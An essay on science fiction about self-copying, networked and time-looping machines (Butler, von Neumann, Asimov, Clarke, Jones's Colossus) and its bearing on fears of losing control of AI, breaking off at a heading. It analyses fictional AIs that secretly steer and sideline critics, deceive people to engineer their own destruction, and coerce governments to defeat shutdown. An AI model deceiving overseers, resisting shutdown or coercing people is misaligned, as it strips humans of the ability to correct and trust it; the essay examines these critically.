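# Science fiction about self-copying, networked and time-looping machines, and its influence on fears of losing control of AI

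## Three ways fictional machines escape control

Between the 1950s and the 1990s, science-fiction writers produced many stories about machine minds that escape human control. Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke, D. F. Jones, John Brunner and Vernor Vinge wrote some of the best known, and films such as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) and *The Terminator* (1984) brought the theme to a much larger audience. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) today often describe similar dangers, such as a program that copies itself out of reach or a system spread too widely for anyone to unplug. Some of these images came from the stories. In other cases the novelists and the engineers had been reading the same science, so a likeness between an old plot and a later fear is poor evidence of where the fear came from.

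Three plot devices recur in this fiction, and they do different things to the off switch.

The simplest way a fictional machine escapes control is by copying itself. In Anatoly Dneprov's Soviet story *Crabs on the Island* (1958), an inventor releases one small metal-eating robot on a desert island. The robot builds others like itself, the copies compete for metal, and the winners grow more dangerous, until a large descendant notices the metal in the inventor's false teeth and kills him. Even if a switch could stop any single crab, someone would have to find every one of them, because one survivor with enough metal could start again. Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin retell the story in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a chapter of their history of self-replicating machines. Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) gave similar powers to a computer program, and researchers at Xerox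 later borrowed his image for real programs.

A mind can also spread over a network. *Colossus*, as Big Think's *The 4 most terrifying AI systems in science fiction* summarises it, concerns an American supercomputer in charge of nuclear missiles that discovers its Soviet counterpart and links up with it. When Washington and Moscow agree to cut the link, the computers threaten to launch, and after one explosion the governments back down. Spreading over a network could protect a machine even without weapons. Sir John Dermot Turing predicts this of real systems in Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*, where he argues that pulling the plug will fail against anything able to distribute itself around the world, since no one place holds it. People could still switch off the network, but they would lose their banks and telephones with it. They could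 also cut the connections between the machine's parts, which may disable a mind whose parts must stay in contact. Dneprov's inventor lacked that option because separate copies can carry on without each other.

The strangest way for a fictional machine to escape control is to act on its own past. Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator*, which KQED describes as designed to function without human input, sends a killer back in time to murder the mother of its future enemy. People try to switch a machine off only once it has proved dangerous, and by then Skynet has already sent its killer to a time before the danger was visible. In the strictest version of this plot, called a causal loop, a later event helps to cause an earlier one that led to it. A 2010 post on the web forum LessWrong, by a user called Roko, described a related effect without time travel. Roko imagined an AI that would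 punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. Fear of the punishment would then push people into building the machine. The threat has a large weakness, because it works only on readers who believe in it.

### Programs, weights and the meaning of control

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. The computer stores the list as numbers, so a program can copy itself or another program as easily as any other file. A network is a set of computers linked so that they can exchange data. If a program sends its own file to another computer on the network and that computer runs it, the program is running in two places. A program that does this without a person's help has replicated itself, and one that moves or copies itself from machine to machine over a network is called a worm. A distributed program, by contrast, is a single computation whose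 parts run on several machines and stay in contact.

A present-day AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model. They do nothing until software loads them from storage and calculates with them, and they must be present wherever the model runs. An instance is one running session of the model. Many instances can use the same stored weights at once, so "the AI copied itself" may mean that a second instance started on the same company's computers, which is routine, or that the weights were copied to a machine the company does not own. Switching off an instance leaves the weights intact, so switching off the model for good requires deleting every stored copy of them. How hard the weights are to move depends largely on their size, which novelists could mostly ignore.

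Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system that acts against their wishes. Official definitions vary, so which stories count depends on the definition used. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) presents two of them. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 describes systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it lists self-replication among the possible sources of the risk. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report, whose definition *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts, instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

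Suppose engineers could clear a worm from a country's computers only by shutting all of them down for a week. The 2025 wording seems to exclude this case because they have a clear path to regaining control. The 2026 wording includes it because that path is extremely expensive. Most fictional network minds are similar cases, which only the 2026 wording covers. The new edition also ties such scenarios to particular abilities, including evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Dneprov's crabs can do neither. They escape control by copying themselves, as machines do in much of the early fiction about self-replication.

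### Butler's machines and von Neumann's

The idea of machines that reproduce is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer writing as Cellarius. Butler had recently read *On the Origin of Species*, and he applied it to engines and clocks. He wrote that machines descend from simpler machines, and that usefulness to people shapes them as natural selection shapes animals. He argued that machines improve much faster than animals, so people are building their own successors and will eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

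Butler expected the machines to treat humans well, because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and deliver their young, at least until they developed reproductive organs of their own. He also raised the question of whether machines could be switched off, asking "what machine dies entirely in every part at one and the same instant?" Then he called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if his readers found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. No machine in the letter copies itself unaided, spreads or resists. People lose control because they have come to depend on the machines they would have to destroy, which is a more ordinary mechanism than anything in *Colossus*.

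It is unclear how seriously Butler meant this. In 1865 he published a second letter that treats machines as extensions of the human body and mostly a benefit. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) is set in a country that has destroyed most of its technology out of fear, and it returns to the darker view in three chapters called "The Book of the Machines". There he dropped the assumption that a machine must reproduce on its own. He pointed out that machines already make other machines, so a whole society of them may reproduce together.

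Butler could not explain how a machine might copy itself, but by 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann could, and he set out the design in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He began from the intuition that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. A machine that builds another must contain a full description of it, plus the apparatus to read the description and do the building, so the parent should be more complicated than its offspring. Living things plainly break this rule. Self-copying also seems to require an endless description, because a machine's complete description of itself would have to include a description of that description, and so on.

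Von Neumann avoided both with a division of labour. A constructor, A, takes the description of any machine and builds that machine out of loose parts floating around it (he thought about a dozen kinds of part would do). A copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it. A controller, C, makes A build the new machine, makes B copy the description, puts the copy inside the new machine and lets it go. Call these three together D. Since D is a machine like any other, someone can write a description of it, I(D), and insert this into D. The result is

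E = D + I(D).

When E runs, A reads I(D) and builds a second D, B copies I(D), and C puts the copy into the second D, which completes a second E. I(D) has to describe only D, not itself, because B copies it without interpreting it. This avoids an endless regress of descriptions. An accidental change in I(D) also passes to the offspring, and von Neumann compared the description to a gene.

The same split helps explain modern AI. A model's weights are like the description, because any file-copying program can duplicate them without interpreting them, but they do something only when suitable software and hardware read them. The analogy also brings out the resources that copying requires, which fiction tends to skip. Von Neumann's machine works only in a reservoir stocked with the right parts, and his theory left out fuel, energy and repair. Taylor and Dorin generalise the point in *The Next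 Evolution*, where they argue that copying is always an interaction between a structure and its surroundings. According to their chapter *From Idea to Reality*, a version of the machine on a grid needed roughly 200,000 squares for itself and its tape. No one ran even a simplified version until Pesavento, who described his working program in 1995 in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*.

Karel Čapek had built a plot around such a description long before, in his play *R.U.R.* (1920). Rebel robots surround the factory that makes them, and the last people alive can bargain only with the document containing the formula for living matter. Without it the robots will wear out and leave no successors. Control of the robots therefore depends on control of a text, much as control of an AI might now depend on control of the file containing its weights.

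### What counts as influence

The close fit between Čapek's play and von Neumann's theory does not show that von Neumann took anything from Čapek. The same caution applies to every pairing of a story with a later machine or fear. A citation, a person's own testimony, a survey or an experiment can show influence.

A citation proves that a writer knew of a work, but it may prove little more. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing said that at some stage people should expect machines to take control, and he referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. Yet the machines in *Erewhon* never take control, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out. Turing may have wanted a familiar reference for an idea he already had.

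Testimony can provide stronger evidence of influence, because people can say how a book affected them. E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence on his work, so the link between *Erewhon* and Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) is more than a guess. For AI researchers, the best source of this kind is *What AI researchers read*, by Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard, which reports interviews with twenty practitioners in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. It found that literature played a part in six areas: research focus, choice of career, the formation of communities, science communication, ethical thinking, and imagining how technology and society might develop together. With only twenty people from one country, this is a pilot study, as the two researchers themselves call it, and people misremember what shaped them. It is still better evidence than what came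 before, because scholars had remarked for decades on science fiction's influence on AI, but empirical studies had been lacking. McCarty (2022) relayed that complaint to a digital humanities mailing list in *AI & SF*.

A survey can measure how many people know a film and whether they share its fears, but it can't easily show whether the film caused those fears, since people who are already afraid may seek out such films. An experiment can test for cause by giving the story to some subjects and withholding it from others, though it covers only the effect it measures. A list of plots can't establish how widely a fear is shared or what caused it. KQED says that HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, made an impression on the public where scientists had not, and then lists several later films about hostile machines. The claim may well be right, but the films are evidence about film-makers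 rather than the public.

Resemblance between two works is least reliable as evidence of influence when their writers share a source. In 1879 George Eliot published a chapter in which machines gain the power to repair and reproduce themselves, and humanity fades away beside them. Butler thought she had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. In *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Taylor and Dorin find that she could easily have reached the idea without him. She had read Darwin within days of publication, had been close to the evolutionary philosopher Herbert Spencer since the early 1850s, and lived with George Henry Lewes, who was writing on whether animals are machines. They also allow that she was perhaps alluding to *Erewhon* on purpose. Her text fits both accounts equally well, so it cannot show which is right.

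In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, read a paper to a Cambridge discussion club describing a machine that learns, copies itself with slight variations, and so evolves by natural selection. Taylor and Dorin trace the paper to the psychology of the time, to Spencer and to Charles Babbage's calculating engines. It was not published until 1994, so hardly anyone who had not heard Marshall read it could have known what it said. Its resemblance to the work of Butler and Eliot therefore does not show that Butler's ideas reached Eliot through Marshall.

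Twentieth-century cases are further complicated because ideas travelled in both directions. Dillon, in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (2022), calls the traffic between science and literature a two-way street and grants that fiction only sometimes anticipates technology. Pulp magazines were printing stories about self-reproducing machines by 1929, well before von Neumann's theory. By 1955 popular science magazines were explaining the theory to general readers, and that year Philip K. Dick published "Autofac", which ends with automatic factories launching seeds of themselves into space. Dick may have read one of those articles, or he may have drawn on a quarter-century of pulp fiction, including his own 1953 story "Second Variety". We can't tell which from the shared date alone, but a letter or an interview could settle it.

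## Asimov's Machines and Multivac

Asimov's sources are easier to trace than Dick's because he wrote about his own work for decades. He recalled in 1964 that when he started out, science fiction robots kept destroying the people who built them, and he was tired of the plot. He wanted robots to have safeguards, as other dangerous tools do. He credited the wording of those safeguards to a conversation on 23 December 1940 with John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*. Campbell said Asimov already had them in his head and only needed to write them down.

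Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics first appeared together in his story "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the First or Second. Because the Second Law outranks the Third, a robot that follows these Laws must shut down when a person tells it to, unless someone would come to harm as a result.

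The First Law's clause against inaction requires a robot to step in when a person is in danger. Asimov said it came from a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough about people who obey the commandment against killing but feel no great duty to keep anyone alive. In "Little Lost Robot", engineers delete the clause because their robots keep wrecking themselves to rescue workers from harmless doses of radiation. This creates a worse problem, because a robot could now drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. Asimov's most powerful machines keep the clause and apply it to the whole world.

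### "The Evitable Conflict"

Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) ends with "The Evitable Conflict", a story set in 2052. Four computers called the Machines run the economy, one for each of the world's four Regions. War, famine and unemployment have ended. The Machines work out what to produce and where. They have no weapons or police, but people follow their answers because the answers have always been right.

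Then the Machines start giving slightly wrong answers. World Steel produces 20,000 long tons too much, the Mexican Canal falls two months behind schedule, the mercury mines at Almaden underproduce, and a food plant at Tientsin lays off workers. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, doesn't think any of this is serious in itself. But he has been told that the Machines cannot err, and he fears that the wars will return if people lose faith in them, so he tests one explanation after another.

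Byerley first considers a fault in the Machines. Their director of research tells him that they correct themselves, and that no human could check them anyway, because mathematicians spent years designing one artificial brain, used it to design a more complicated one, and so on through ten steps. When Byerley gives a Machine the steel figures and asks what went wrong, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." He next considers false data, but the head of the Northern Region assures him that a Machine rejects any figure that conflicts with the rest of its data, such as an average July temperature of 57°F in Iowa. Finally, he considers disobedience. He finds members of the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who resent taking instructions from a computer, behind one error after another. He concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' answers to discredit the Machines, and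 he plans to outlaw the Society.

Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that disobedience can't explain the errors. When an executive disobeys a Machine, his disobedience becomes part of its data, and the Machine biases its next answer just enough that his deviation brings him to the right result. She believes the Machines are making the errors on purpose, because each error has hurt a member of the Society. Rama Vrasayana lost his iodine plant to a more efficient rival. Francisco Villafranca, the canal's engineer, left his post after a cave-in. The company that ran the Almaden mines is selling up. In her view, the Machines are easing their opponents out of positions where they could do damage, while harming each of them as little as possible.

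Calvin admits that this is a guess, and the evidence for it is weak because Byerley's theory also predicts that people who ignore good advice will do badly. Two details favour Calvin's theory: Villafranca swore that he had followed the Machine's figures and that it gave different ones afterwards, and Vrasayana never got the warning to modernise that a Machine would normally have given him. Calvin also predicts that any move against the Society will fail, but the story ends before Byerley can try.

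### From one person to humanity

Calvin's theory depends on a change to the First Law. She says that because the Machines work for all of humanity, their version is "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm." She reasons that economic dislocation harms humanity more than anything else, and that the most likely cause of a future dislocation is the destruction of the Machines. The Machines must therefore protect themselves first, for humanity's sake.

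Self-protection is the Third Law, ranked below obedience. But once human welfare depends on the Machines, protecting themselves becomes part of the First Law, and an order to shut down no longer binds them. No engineer in the story chose that priority. It follows from a benevolent rule and the economy's dependence on the Machines, so the story still reads as an argument that an AI needn't value its own survival to resist being switched off, as long as it has a goal it can pursue only while running.

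The change also weakens the protection of individuals. The original First Law forbids harming Villafranca at all, while the wider one allows a small harm to him if it prevents a large harm to billions of people. Avoiding harm can also justify secrecy. In the earlier story "Liar!", a mind-reading robot tells people comforting falsehoods because it counts hurt feelings as harm. Calvin thinks the Machines similarly refuse to explain themselves because people would be unhappy to learn how far the Machines are steering them.

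Asimov returned to the wider rule 35 years later, in *Robots and Empire* (1985), where the robot R. Daneel Olivaw names it the Zeroth Law because it outranks the First. By then Asimov seems to have trusted it less. Another robot, Giskard, acts on the Zeroth Law, and his uncertainty about whether he has helped humanity destroys his brain. The Machines of 1950 appear to have no difficulty deciding what injures humanity, but in *Foundation and Earth* (1986) Daneel concedes that robots could never do this in practice, because humanity, unlike a human being, is an abstraction.

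Asimov had meant the Laws to prevent plots in which robots seek to rule people, but he had also found another way around them that left them in place. In "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), two robots reason about what the word "human" ought to mean, decide that they fit it better than people do, and wait for the day when they will rule.

### "The Last Question"

Asimov's computer Multivac appears in more than a dozen stories published between 1955 and 1983. He modelled its name on UNIVAC, an early mainframe, and changed its specifications to suit each plot. In "The Last Question" (1956), his favourite of his own short stories, Multivac is the first in a line of computers that outlasts the universe.

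The question is about entropy, which is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out into forms that can no longer do work. It keeps rising in the universe as a whole, so eventually every star goes out. In 2061, people learn with Multivac's help to run the whole Earth on sunlight, and two tipsy technicians bet five dollars on whether anyone could ever reverse entropy. When they ask Multivac, it replies that it has insufficient data for a meaningful answer. Over the next ten trillion years, people ask its successors the same question and get the same reply.

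| Computer | When people consult it | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Multivac | 2061 | Miles of machinery buried on Earth |
| Microvac | During the settlement of other stars | A metal rod running the length of a family's spaceship |
| Galactic AC | About 20,000 years after Multivac | A thousand feet across, on a world of its own; people reach it through two-inch contacts |
| Universal AC | When minds have left their bodies | A globe two feet wide, with the rest in hyperspace |
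| Cosmic AC | When almost all stars are white dwarfs | Entirely in hyperspace, and neither matter nor energy |
| AC | After the last star | Hyperspace |

As Asimov's computers move into hyperspace, his fictional realm outside ordinary space, people understand them less and less. Multivac's attendants know its general plan, though they already can't correct it quickly enough by hand. By the time of the Universal AC, no living person has had any part in making one. Each Universal AC spends a million years or more gathering the data to design a better successor, which then absorbs its knowledge and individuality. The statistician I. J. Good later used the term "intelligence explosion" for a rapid series of machines designing better machines. Asimov describes such a series, but a much slower one. The Cosmic AC is entirely outside space, so people can't unplug it.

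No one in the story wants to shut AC down. As the stars die, human minds merge with it one at a time, until only AC remains. Matter, energy, space and time end, and AC continues to exist only because it has one question left to answer. It works through every possible relationship in its data and discovers how to reverse entropy. With no one left to tell, it demonstrates the answer by saying "LET THERE BE LIGHT!", and there is light.

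The line comes from Genesis, and it invites the reader to suppose that a machine of this sort began our own universe too. One of the technicians even mentions "the original cosmic explosion, whatever that was". On that reading the history of the world is a chain, in which U stands for a universe and AC for the machine that grows up inside it:

U₁ → AC₁ → U₂ → AC₂ → U₃ → …

Every arrow points forward in time. The pattern repeats, but each machine owes its existence to an earlier universe and begins a later one, so nothing helps to cause itself. In a causal loop, such as time-travel plots use, the same universe would have to stand at both ends:

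U → AC → U

In "The Last Question", Asimov narrates only one universe producing the computer AC, and AC then creating a second universe. He blurs the order slightly by having time end and AC work through a "timeless interval", so a determined reader could take the second universe to be the first. The text doesn't require that reading, so the story loops only in the sense that its ending resembles a beginning.

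The story's optimism depends on AC's purpose surviving every redesign, although no human checked the later ones. Trillions of years after the bet, AC is still working on a half-drunk technician's question, and Asimov gives no reason why it should be. If a single Universal AC had dropped the question or understood it differently, the people of its time could hardly have noticed, and they had no means of repairing the next machine.

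### A machine that wants to die

In Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), the machine's purpose does change. This version of Multivac keeps a file on each of Earth's four billion people and issues a daily list of the crimes they are likely to commit, so that officers can prevent them. It then reports a plot to destroy Multivac itself and blames Joseph Manners, a mild man in Baltimore. Ali Othman, the co-ordinator handling the case, has Manners watched, then confined to his house, then arrested, but the probability of the crime rises from 12.3 to 22.4 per cent.

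Manners has no such plan. But Multivac files children under their fathers, and his sixteen-year-old son, Ben, goes to a public terminal to ask how he can help. Multivac directs Ben to its interior and tells him to move a small lever when a light turns red, which would burn out enough circuits to need a month of repairs. Two men catch him just in time.

Othman realises that Multivac chose the family because Ben looks like a page who works in the building, and that it accused the father so that the son would come asking for help. The prediction nearly caused the event it predicted. This requires no time travel, because the forecast comes first and people react to it. Multivac was still clumsy at deception. Its instructions forced it to report the rising danger and to keep a record of what it had told Ben. Othman expects it to learn to hide such things with practice. He asks it what it wants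 more than anything else, and it answers on a small card, "I want to die."

He blames the burden people have put on Multivac. For fifty years they have given it their secrets and troubles, and they are about to add their diseases. They also can no longer do without it. His superior thinks that losing Multivac even briefly would have brought down the government and the economy. This loss of control is unusual because people can't make sure that the machine stays on.

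"All the Troubles of the World" weakens Calvin's case for trusting the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict". Although the Machines protect themselves and Multivac tries to destroy itself, they use nearly the same method. Each gives misleading answers to people who trust it and conceals its purpose. An official who sees only a run of odd errors can't tell whether the computer is protecting humanity or arranging its own death.

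### Should people approve?

In the last scene of "The Evitable Conflict," Byerley calls the Machines' rule horrible, and Calvin replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!" She argues that people never controlled their future because they were always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces that they didn't understand. The Machines understand those forces and have ended war. Their victims suffer little harm. Vrasayana, for example, now works as an engineer in the plant that replaced his. If the alternative is another world war with atomic weapons, it seems better to lose control that nobody really had.

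COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*, a short reading of the story, describes an unresolved tension between anxiety about lost control and the view that such control never existed. Deseret News, rereading the story in March 2026, also concluded that Asimov leaves the choice to the reader. Asimov complicates that choice, because the preceding story strongly hints that Byerley, who speaks up for human self-government, is himself a robot. Calvin already favours secret benevolent rule in that earlier story, long before she finds an example of it. She says that a robot would make the best possible ruler, and that it would leave office after a decent term without ever letting people know that a robot had governed them.

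The weak point in Calvin's argument is her comparison of the Machines to the climate. Unlike a drought, the Machines single out their critics, and by removing them they remove the people most likely to notice a mistake. Calvin also concedes that no human knows what humanity's ultimate good is. She says it might be a farming society with fewer people, or a rigid caste system, and the Machines would take everyone there without telling them. No outcome could then count against her argument, because she could treat prosperity as evidence that the Machines are wise and misery as a possible stage on the way to something better.

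Approving of the Machines therefore depends on trusting that the First Law survived ten rounds of machines designing machines, and that a computer can calculate what harms humanity. Asimov assumes both. Three years earlier, in "With Folded Hands" (1947), Jack Williamson had started from almost the same rule and imagined a terrible outcome. His robots exist to serve people and guard them from harm, but they prevent every risk and every unhappiness until people have nothing left to do but sit still. The main difference between the two stories is how broadly the machines interpret "harm", and people have no say in that in either story.

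Asimov himself made the opposing case in "The Life and Times of Multivac", which *The New York Times Magazine* published in January 1975 and *Creative Computing* reprinted in 1976. In the story, Multivac looks after the few people who remain. A woman named Noreen says that people live worthlessly and that more help will soften them to death. Bakst reminds her of the twentieth century and says that people now live long, secure and happy lives. When he is accused of asking for help in breeding people who would accept slavery under Multivac, he answers that he merely suggested "a more contented humanity". He nevertheless disables Multivac, and the story ends with him asking his silent companions whether this isn't what they wanted.

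### The Laws outside fiction

Researchers have used the Three Laws in their work, and some have said so in print. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, called a 1994 paper *The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)* and named Asimov as their inspiration. They were building software agents that carry out tasks on a computer, and they pointed out that an agent told to free some disk space might delete irreplaceable files. They tried to make part of the First Law precise enough for a planning program, using one kind of constraint that forbids the agent to disturb certain things and another that makes it restore what it has changed. The paper is documented evidence that Asimov supplied the problem, though the solution came from research on automated planning.

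Other scholars have criticized the Laws. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argued in 2008 that they are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics. Her main example came from Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man", in which bullies order a thoughtful robot to take itself apart. Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist at Yale, told Deseret News that applying such principles "requires tremendous social knowledge". He asked how a robot would determine whether someone holding a knife over a fallen soldier is a combatant, a noncombatant or a medic.

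There is less evidence that "The Evitable Conflict" and "The Last Question" influenced engineers than there is for the Laws. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem praised the central theme of "The Evitable Conflict" as valuable for thinking about the future, and the 2004 film *I, Robot* gave the Machines' role to a computer called VIKI. These examples show that the story reached other writers and filmmakers, but not that it influenced AI research. The case for "The Last Question" is even weaker, since it rests only on the resemblance between the story's self-designing computers and Good's intelligence explosion.

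A more basic objection is that nobody can write such laws into a modern AI model. In Asimov's later robot stories, the Laws are part of the mathematics of the robot's brain, and designers would need about a century to work out a brain without them. A trained model has no equivalent foundation, and its weights contain no line where an engineer could insert "do not harm a human being". Developers can reward a model for following a written rule, include the rule in its instructions, or run a separate program that blocks some of its outputs. These methods make violations less likely but do not rule them out, as the design of Asimov's robots does.

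Language models have probably weakened Wallach's objection somewhat. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can often identify what a medic with a knife might be doing, which it could not have learned from any list of rules. But a model that interprets a rule correctly won't necessarily follow it, and the problem of building the rule into the model remains.

Asimov claimed less for the Three Laws than many of his admirers do. In 1981 he called them obvious and said they apply to every tool, which should be safe to use, do its job, and survive the work unless safety or the job requires its destruction. When asked whether people would use the Laws to govern robots, he said they were the only way for rational human beings to deal with robots, or with anything else, but that human beings are not always rational. In 1986 he told an interviewer that he had published 20 million or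 more words and expected only the 60 or so in the Three Laws to survive another century.

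## Clarke's telephone network and Jones's Colossus

Asimov's computers think because engineers, or earlier computers, designed them to. In the 1960s Arthur C. Clarke imagined instead that a mind could appear without a designer once enough simple parts were connected. His short story "Dial F for Frankenstein" begins on 1 December 1975, just after satellites have joined the world's telephone exchanges into one system. Every telephone on Earth rings at once, and people who answer hear only a strange roaring. A group of engineers suspects that the network has woken up and that the ringing was its first cry. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* quotes the journalist John Markoff's summary, in which the network behaves like a newborn baby and causes global chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems.

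History of Information says the story first appeared in 1961, while SF Encyclopedia places it in the January 1964 issue of *Playboy*. The later date is more credible because it is tied to a specific magazine issue. If it is correct, Clarke's first readers already knew of satellites that could carry telephone calls, since Telstar had done so in 1962.

### Why joining telephones doesn't make a mind

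The engineers in the story compare the telephone network to a brain, which consists of billions of neurons, each too simple to think. The network likewise consists of simple switches. They reason that if thought comes from connecting enough simple parts, a large enough telephone network should start to think. The satellites have just created a network of that size.

The analogy fails because a neuron and a telephone switch do different things with the signals they receive. A switch in an exchange connects one line to another, holds the connection during the call and then releases it. A neuron combines signals from thousands of other neurons, and some of them affect it much more than others. Artificial neural networks use a simplified version of this:

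output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the incoming signals, each w is the strength of one connection, and f determines how strongly the unit responds to the total. Learning consists of changing the w's, which are the weights of a present-day model. Adding connections adds more w's but doesn't give them useful values.

Before training, a language model usually has all its units and connections in place, but its weights are random numbers, so it answers every question with gibberish. Training changes the weights but not the connections. Clarke was right that size matters, since larger models generally learn more. But an untrained model computes nothing useful at any size, and Clarke's telephone network could not be trained this way, because its switches have no weights to adjust.

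Babies cry and suck without training because evolution has already organised their brains, and ancestors who did so were more likely to survive. Clarke's telephone network is also untrained but has no such history, so he has no way to explain why it would seek anything, or how it could tell a missile base from any other building. Real telephone networks do adjust themselves, for example by sending calls around busy lines. These adjustments make them better at carrying calls, as their engineers intended.

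The statistician I. J. Good considered the same problem at about the same time in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He expected that the first machine to surpass people would contain a vast number of artificial neurons, but he argued that it would also need some physical form of memory and meaning. To explain how the brain provides these, he adapted the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that neurons which are repeatedly active together form a group that comes to stand for something. On this account, experience has to organise the connections before they can support thought.

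### Clarke and the World Wide Web

Writers often credit "Dial F for Frankenstein" with helping to inspire Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web in 1989. FactorDaily's *Reading Playboy for the stories* reports that Berners-Lee named the story as one of many influences on the Web. SF Encyclopedia repeats the claim but applies it to the Internet, the older network that the Web runs on, which Berners-Lee did not invent. Both reports are second-hand, and the confusion between the Web and the Internet suggests that people have repeated the claim without checking it.

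Berners-Lee's own account of the Web's beginnings, *Weaving The Web* (1999), opens with a different book. He recalls naming an early program Enquire after *Enquire Within upon Everything*, a Victorian advice manual he had noticed in his parents' house as a child. He describes the manual as a portal to a world of information and calls it a primitive starting point for the Web. Clarke could also have influenced him, but this account doesn't support the claim. Even if Berners-Lee did credit Clarke's story, that would show that Clarke had encouraged an engineer to connect things, not that he had made anyone afraid of losing control.

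### Two computers and their missiles

The British novelist D. F. Jones started with machines that could already think. In his novel *Colossus* (1966) and its 1970 film adaptation, the United States gives a computer complete control of its nuclear weapons. A 1967 Kirkus review of the novel quoted the President's cheerful announcement that defence is now "the responsibility of a machine". Its builders have sealed Colossus inside the Rocky Mountains, where nobody can reach it. In the film it has its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat.

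The government builds Colossus this way because a threat to retaliate deters an enemy only if the enemy believes it, and a machine won't panic or lose its nerve. An off switch would also give enemy agents something to attack. The features that make Colossus a good deterrent therefore make it impossible to stop. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", an option the Americans give up before Colossus has disobeyed any orders.

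After Colossus finds its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, both governments agree to let the two communicate. In the film, the computers begin with simple multiplication, such as 2 × 1 = 2, and quickly reach mathematics that no human can follow. The two leaders worry that the machines may be exchanging military secrets, and make the first of several attempts to regain control.

| What people try | How it fails | Does the failure depend on the missiles? |
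|---|---|---|
| The leaders cut the link | Each computer launches a missile at the other's country, and the leaders restore the link | Yes. The computers have no other way to make them do it |
| Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, secretly meets Guardian's designer | The computers find out and order the Soviets to kill Guardian's designer | Partly. Surveillance exposes the meeting, but in the film the Soviets obey because of a threat to Moscow |
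| In the film, programmers feed Colossus a test program meant to overload it | Colossus withstands it and has the programmers executed | The overload would fail anyway, but Colossus needs the missiles to get people to carry out the executions |
| Technicians secretly disable the warheads during maintenance | Colossus notices and detonates warheads where they stand; in the novel it also destroys Los Angeles | Mostly. Colossus has to spot the sabotage, but it stops the plan by using the weapons |

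The computers use their intelligence to notice what people are doing and their missiles to make people obey. If Colossus had no missiles, the leaders could cut the link and ignore its complaints. They still couldn't reach the computer, but they would have much less need to. The missiles would be nearly as dangerous without the intelligence. The Soviet doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) can't think, but nobody can stop it safely either, because it goes off automatically after a nuclear attack or if anyone tries to disarm it.

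Colossus also misjudges people. Forbin persuades it that he and his colleague Cleo Markham are lovers who need privacy, and they use their time alone to plan the sabotage. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes Colossus as "practically omnipotent", but the lie fools it, at least for a while. People can't freely try other tricks of this kind, because a failed one leads to thousands of deaths.

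In Clarke's story the link between machines creates a mind, but Colossus and Guardian can already think before they are linked, and the link turns them from rivals into allies. Each government had relied on the two computers remaining enemies, because neither could then threaten the whole world without facing the other's missiles. In the film, Colossus then announces that it and Guardian have become one system, which leaves no opponent able to deter it.

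A short essay on the film, *Colossus*, criticises the plot for requiring audiences to accept that both superpowers have irrevocably given up control of their missiles, and calls the President's attitude bizarrely complacent. The criticism is fair, since a government could automate much of its defence and still require a human to authorise a launch. Later film-makers nevertheless used a similar premise, most famously for Skynet in *The Terminator*.

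Colossus does what its builders asked. As Strange Horizons notes in an essay on the film, Colossus is meant to prevent war, and it concludes that it can do so only by ruling the species that starts wars. In a speech reproduced in TCM's *The Forbin Project*, it offers humanity a choice between "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". Asimov's Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" also end war by taking control, but the First Law makes them do as little harm as they can. Colossus has no such rule, so it considers destroying a city acceptable if that brings peace. It tells Forbin that he will come to love it. He answers "Never!" in the film and a less certain "Never?" at the end of the novel.

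### Good's ultraintelligent machine

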